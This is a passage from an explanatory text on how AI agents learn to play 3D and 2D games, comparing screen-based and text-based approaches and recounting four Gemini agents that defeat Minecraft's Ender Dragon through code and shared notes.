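Agents can avoid most of that second problem by not playing from the screen. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four agents that played by writing programs and reading text had diamonds within two hours, and went on to defeat the Ender Dragon.

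### What each approach used in place of exploration

None of these agents found diamonds by exploring the ordinary game from nothing. The table shows what each one had instead:

| Agent | Practice in the game | Recordings of people | Other help | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome, MineRL 2021 | 35,000 hours | none mentioned | hand-designed actions and rewards | 21% (15 minutes) |
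| Video PreTraining with reinforcement learning | 194,000 hours | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours with actions | rewards for items | almost 20% (10 minutes) |
| DreamerV3 | 1,400 hours | none | faster block breaking, simple crafting, rewards for items | 0.4% (30 minutes) |
| Dreamer 4 | none | 2,541 hours with actions | list of 25 tasks | 0.7% (60 minutes) |

The success rates can't be used to rank the agents, because the agents had different time limits and controls. For example, DreamerV3's 0.4% came from an easier version of the game than Dreamer 4's 0.7%, but DreamerV3 had to discover the whole chain of steps by itself.

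In each case, the help made useful actions more likely or gave the agent feedback sooner, but it did not show the agent where the diamonds were. An agent therefore had to overcome sparse reward and the long sequence of actions before it mattered that the ore was hidden.

Hidden information should matter most at the last step, when the agent has an iron pickaxe and must search underground for a diamond. Dreamer 4 found one in only about 2% of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe. It made the pickaxe after 13 minutes on average and could play for 60, so it had plenty of time to search. Its short memory may have led it to search the same places again, or the recordings may have contained too few successful searches to learn from. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap did not test these explanations separately.

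Baker and colleagues' agent found a diamond in nearly a quarter of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe, about the same share as for people. The ore was just as well hidden from that agent, but the agent had practised the search in the real game and learned efficient ways to dig.

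## General-purpose models in 3D games, through the screen and through text

The agents that found diamonds in Minecraft learned to play from recordings, from rewards for intermediate items, or from both. A general-purpose model starts with relevant knowledge because its training data include guides to popular games and a vast number of pictures of doors, trees and ladders.

General-purpose models now play 3D games in two ways. Some receive the screen image and respond with key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. Others read a text description of the game instead and write programs that control the character. Only some of these systems use reinforcement learning. Others learned by imitation or had no training on the game they were playing.

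### From images to keys and mouse

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, turned Gemini Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, into a player of 3D games. A person gives the agent an instruction, and it then repeats these steps:

1. It receives the latest screen image at 720p, which has about 130 times as many pixels as DQN's 84-by-84 frames.
2. It adds the image to a history of recent frames, instructions, and its own reasoning and replies.
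3. It writes a short text in a fixed format, which can contain reasoning, a reply to the user and a series of actions.
4. An ordinary program converts the actions into mouse movements, clicks and key presses.

The agent gets no other information from the game. It learned to play through supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to reproduce example outputs. Most of the examples were human recordings that paired an instruction with screen images, key presses and mouse movements. The SIMA Team also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data, which they found crucial for preserving the model's ability to reason and hold a conversation.

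The recordings covered seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments. The SIMA Team tested the agent on two games it had not trained on. ASKA, a Viking survival game, came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data probably included little about it. The other was Minecraft, where the agent attempted 50 tasks from the MineDojo test suite. The internet has a lot of material about Minecraft, so these tasks test whether information about a game can make up for a lack of practice in it.

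SIMA 2 had significantly higher success rates in both games, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*. Overall, it completed about 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2, a Gemini-Powered Agent*.

SIMA 2 can also learn by trial and error in a game for which it has no recordings. One model proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and a second model scores the attempt. This is a way around sparse reward, because the agent can earn a score for any task the first model can describe, even if the game rarely awards points. But the reward depends on the second model correctly assessing what happened.

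*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a similar agent that learned from over 20,000 hours of recorded play, along with other data. Its three basic actions are moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys. The recordings contain an action every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and over 90% of these actions repeat the previous one. A model could therefore predict most actions correctly by copying the previous one, without learning when to do something new.

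To prevent this, the training gives less weight to repeated actions. The k-th identical action in a row has the weight

w = (½)^(k−1)

If a player holds down the forward key for ten steps, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so the ten steps together count for about two.

Game-TARS also learned from players who spoke their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute as they played. This taught the model to write out its reasoning at important moments rather than at every step. The recorded key presses lagged slightly behind the images, so a model trained on them could learn to infer an action from its visible effect, as Video PreTraining's labelling model does. Because a model playing the game must choose an action before any effect is visible, ByteDance's team corrected the timing by tracking the mouse pointer on the screen.

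Most of this training was imitation. One later stage, rejection fine-tuning, resembles reinforcement learning in that the model produces several outputs and trains on those that pass a check. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lumine, another agent from 2025, also learned from annotated recordings.

*Game-TARS* reports that its agent succeeded about twice as often as the best earlier model on Minecraft tasks and came close to the performance of first-time human players in unfamiliar 3D web games. In ViZDoom, the agent outperformed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. None of those models was built specifically to play games, so the result does not show how Game-TARS would compare with the Doom agents trained from scratch with reinforcement learning.

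### A long 2D game before and after reinforcement learning

General-purpose models can do badly in 2D games too. *Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Super Mario Land, a side-scrolling game in which a good run takes more than 100 turns. At each turn, the model receives the current frame and the rules. It describes the screen, explains its plan and names up to two buttons to hold down for a fixed number of frames. The score is how far Mario gets to the right.

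Shi and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on five levels. These are the average distances on those levels:

| Model | Distance | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 310 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 348 | 15% |
| GLM-4.6V | 513 | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no game training | 270 | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 262 | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reinforcement learning only | 1,355 | 59% |
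| Qwen3-VL-8B, both | 1,512 | 65% |

A single frame does not show which way an enemy is moving, so these models lacked information that even the early Atari agents had. But this explains little of the small model's low score before training, because after training it got more than five times as far while still receiving only one frame per turn.

The reward was the distance Mario moved in each turn, so the model got feedback every turn. GRPO, a popular method for training language models, still brought little or no improvement. It compares several attempts with their average and uses no critic. PPO, which uses a critic, worked much better. A language model's critic usually estimates a value after every token, which means many estimates per turn. Shi and colleagues instead used a small convolutional network that makes one estimate per turn from the screen. This made credit assignment easier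 and needed far less computation.

Pretraining also reduced the practice needed. On one section of the first level, a PPO agent trained from scratch needed about twice as many samples as the pretrained agent to reach a similar score, even after Shi and colleagues had limited it to eight useful button combinations. With all 22 combinations, it improved only slowly. The benefit of pretraining was larger in the Video PreTraining experiments in Minecraft, where the agent without it never learned to collect logs reliably. Prior knowledge probably matters more when the reward is sparse.

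The trained model improved less outside the situations it had practised. It scored 32% higher than the untrained model from new starting points in the same levels, 42% higher in five unseen levels and 23% higher in Super Mario Bros.

### What still goes wrong with images alone

In a 3D game, a model must also work out from a flat image where the character can walk. *PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 114 tasks in Pokémon Legends: Z-A, which is set in a busy 3D city. The agent has to reach a place, find a target or interact with a character within 360 steps. The camera follows the character from behind. At each turn, the agent receives the current and previous front views, plus one view to each side, and chooses up to three commands, such as moving forward or turning left. With the side views, it does not have to spend turns looking sideways, unlike an agent in an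 ordinary first-person game.

Zhang and colleagues also developed GraphEvo, which lets a model improve over repeated attempts at the same task. After each round, a language model reviews what went wrong. It then writes new advice, defines useful sequences of commands, and adjusts the images, for example by raising the contrast. A small network predicts which combination of changes will work best, and the agent tries that one next. Like reinforcement learning, GraphEvo uses trial and error with a score, but it never changes the weights of the model playing the game.

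| Model | Success without practice | Success with GraphEvo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.5% | 78.6% |

The newer GPT model did as well without practice as the older one did after ten rounds of practice, so failure rates in this area go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4's success rate with GraphEvo was 60.2%. Removing the image adjustments lowered it the most, to 39.8%, while removing the advice lowered it to 47.0% and removing the command sequences lowered it to 50.4%.

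Zhang and colleagues describe three common kinds of failure:

- The agent sees open ground behind a fence or other barrier and tries to walk there.
- It avoids walls but gets stuck on smaller things, such as a planter or a bystander.
- It keeps trying doors and lifts that have nothing to do with the task.

In the first two cases, the obstacle is usually on the screen, so the problem is mainly perception. Even GPT-6.1 Sol failed to change position in 11% of the steps where it tried to move.

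The number of states does not explain the difficulty either. Counting only the character's position and heading, Zhang and colleagues estimate between 67,320 and 870,840 states per map. The ten-step Bank Heist task in Atari has over four million states, and PPO learned it quickly. The estimate leaves out other characters and progress in the story, so the true counts are much larger, but the failures above can occur even in an empty street.

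Xu and colleagues tested navigation almost in isolation, using the hand-programmed controller described earlier. Because the controller is neither a general-purpose model nor trained by reinforcement learning, its results show what recognising exits can achieve without broader knowledge. The team chose six routes in Dark Souls, Dark Souls III, Elden Ring and Black Myth: Wukong, disabled every enemy, and avoided places where the player has to jump. Each route had six checkpoints, and each version of the controller made ten attempts.

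The best version completed the easiest route, in Dark Souls III, in five of its ten attempts. It reached 88% of the checkpoints there, but missing one checkpoint made an attempt fail. No version completed the Elden Ring route or one of the two Dark Souls routes. In some failures, the controller identified the right exit but could not get there. On one staircase, for instance, the character repeatedly caught on a lamp post and the edges of the steps.

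Xu and colleagues also gave the controller a memory of views in which it had earlier chosen a bad direction. In Elden Ring, this raised the share of checkpoints reached from 38% to 52%, but on the easiest route, completed attempts fell from five to two. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the memory hurt performance on that route, but it did not solve the problem there.

Current models come closer to people on a wider range of games. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 held-out web games with 287 tasks. First-time human players completed 51.8% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 up to 41.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol up to 40.1%. But the game paused while a model chose an action, whereas people had to play in real time. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well models would play games that demand quick reactions, such as most first-person shooters.

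### Reading the game's data instead of the screen

Many games keep exact positions and speeds in memory, and a program that reads them does not have to interpret an image. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine browser games with five tasks each. They wrote a set of rules for every game, which chose actions from the game's internal data. They also tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large general-purpose model, on screenshots. The game paused every 50 milliseconds, so the model had time to respond. These are the success rates in some of the games:

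| Game | Model, from screenshots | Hand-written rules, from game data |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard Match-3 | 80.1% | 96.2% |
| Edge Surf | 21.9% | 76.7% |
| Run 3 | 9.3% | 89.9% |
| Pac-Man | 7.6% | 100% |
| Temple Run 2 | 0% | 100% |
| All nine games | 16.0% | 93.0% |

The model did well in Orchard Match-3, a tile-matching puzzle that doesn't require quick reactions. Pac-Man normally shows the whole maze from above, so hidden information is unlikely to explain the model's low score in that game. Reading the game's data can therefore help a great deal even when the screen shows everything, because it provides exact numbers in place of an image that must be interpreted. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, though, because the rules also contained their writers' knowledge of how to play.

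Zhou and colleagues used these rules to train a much smaller model that plays from the screen. The model first imitated the rules and then played for itself, while the researchers used the rules to evaluate each action. The second stage included reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. The finished model succeeded in 57.8% of attempts, about 40 percentage points more than the best untrained model they tested. Arnold, the Doom agent, had similarly used labels from the game engine only during training.

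Programs that read game data are also faster and cheaper to run. In Jiang and colleagues' project, GPT-6.1 Sol either played from screenshots or wrote a program to play the game. The program could read only information that a person could see or work out from the screen. Playing from screenshots cost $54.70 per hour of play. Writing the program cost $10.80 per game and running it cost $0.13 per hour, so the program was cheaper overall after 12 minutes of play. It also recorded 22 times as many steps per hour, because the game did not have to wait for the model to respond.

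### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

The most ambitious example of the text approach is a run from October 2026. Faldor and colleagues gave four Gemini 4 Argon agents one goal in a newly generated Minecraft world: to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents had to do the following:

1. Make iron tools and build a portal to the Nether, a second dimension full of lava and monsters.
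2. Find a fortress there and collect blaze rods, then get ender pearls from creatures called Endermen.
3. Combine these into twelve Eyes of Ender and use them to open a portal in an underground stronghold.
4. Go through the portal to the End, a third dimension, destroy ten crystals that heal the dragon, and kill it.

The agents played Minecraft through text, without seeing pixels or pressing keys. Each wrote short JavaScript programs, for example to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, carried out these commands. The agent then received text with its position, health and inventory, anything it had found, and any errors. The agent's instructions contained no game strategy.

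The run was not reinforcement learning, because it did not train the model at any stage. The agents could improve only through the notes and programs they wrote. They also did not have to discover the rules of Minecraft by trial and error, because Gemini 4 Argon's training data contain a great deal about the game.

| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 h 42 min | The portal to the Nether is open |
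| 5 h 30 min | The team has 15 ender pearls |
| 10 h 46 min | An agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End is open |
| about 21 h | An agent points out that the crystals keep healing the dragon |
| 27 h 14 min | The dragon is dead |

The agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and died 605 times. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. The text interface made the chain of decisions far shorter. Each agent wrote about 700 programs in 27 hours, whereas an agent using a keyboard would have had almost two million chances to act at Minecraft's 20 steps a second.

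Human players take a median of 45 hours to finish the game, according to figures that Faldor and colleagues cite. The four agents used about 109 hours of game time in total, on the Easy setting, so by that measure they were slower than the median player. The run cost about $520 at introductory prices. It was a single attempt, so it does not show how often the agents would succeed. Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon with AI agents. One gave its agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a world chosen in advance, with the difficulty set to Peaceful.

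### What Mineflayer reveals

Mineflayer gives an agent the exact type and position of the blocks around the character, including blocks behind solid rock that the screen does not show. A human player usually has to dig to find diamond ore, and Dreamer 4 often failed at this stage. A Mineflayer program can look up nearby ore and go straight to it. This helps explain how the team got diamonds within two hours, although the run did not measure how much difference this made.

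The library also gave the agents the dragon's exact health and a number for its current phase of behaviour, which a human player would have to judge from its movements. A plugin planned routes around obstacles, so an agent only had to name a destination. Many of the failures in PokeGym, such as walking into a planter, would rarely happen with this interface. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse is still much harder.

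Mineflayer removed most of the difficulty of seeing and moving, and revealed much of the hidden information nearby, but the game was still partially observable. The interface describes only an agent's surroundings, so the agents had to search for the Nether fortress and the stronghold, and remember where things were after moving away.

### Finding the stronghold

Faldor and colleagues' agents found the stronghold with geometry. When a player throws an Eye of Ender, it flies towards the nearest stronghold. An agent called janesick threw two from different places and recorded each one's position every 50 milliseconds to get its direction. If the throws started at points P₁ and P₂ and the eyes flew in directions u₁ and u₂, the stronghold should be near the point where the two lines cross:

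P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

Here t₁ and t₂ are the distances from the two starting points. The equation holds for both horizontal coordinates, which gives two equations for two unknowns. In janesick's program, one line started at (17.5, −164.5) and had the direction (0.324, −0.946). The solution for t₁ was about 1,280 blocks, which put the crossing at (432, −1376). The portal room was actually at (463, −1406), so the estimate was off by

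√(31² + 30²) ≈ 43 blocks

or 43 metres, since one block is a metre.

Human players can also throw eyes of ender from two places, but this agent had exact coordinates and a program to solve the equations. Two throws gave it enough information to locate a place more than a kilometre away, so it did not need to explore at random. In POMDP terms, the agent acted to gain information. Recurrent game-playing agents typically do not learn to plan such actions. In this case, the method probably came from the model's existing knowledge.

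### Remembering for more than a day

No agent could keep the whole run in its working context, the text that a model can use at one time. When the context grew too long, the system condensed it, so the agent had to save anything it would need later. Each agent had private notes and access to a shared set. The agents recorded the coordinates of chests, portals and dangers, along with lessons about their tools. Unlike an LSTM's memory, these notes could keep an exact position for hours, and other agents could use the shared ones.

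A discovery by one agent could therefore help all four. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent called gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents.

Messages also helped in emergencies. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, which would disappear if nobody picked them up in time. The drowned agent and a teammate sent a third agent the exact location and the deadline, and that agent collected the eyes with two and a half minutes to spare.

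But a written memory is useful only if it is correct. One agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent sent a correction two minutes later. One second after burning to death, another agent reported that it was bringing back twelve blaze powder, and a teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. An uncorrected error could have misled four agents instead of one.

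### Learning how to beat the dragon

Almost 14 of the 27 hours passed after the portal to the End was open. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, they wrote down rules, such as never waiting on the arrival platform and approaching the dragon only when it had landed. These rules did not address the main problem, that the crystals kept healing the dragon to full health.

An agent pointed this out about 21 hours into the run, almost eight hours after the portal had opened. Information about the crystals is easy to find online and was probably in the model's training data, so the agents may have known about them without using that knowledge. They could read the dragon's exact health, but they couldn't tell from it why the dragon kept recovering. This resembles credit assignment, because the agents had to work out which part of a long, complicated fight caused the result.

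The crystals stood on tall pillars. The agent worked out that the team could stack dirt to climb up beside each pillar, punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. The team took another four hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.
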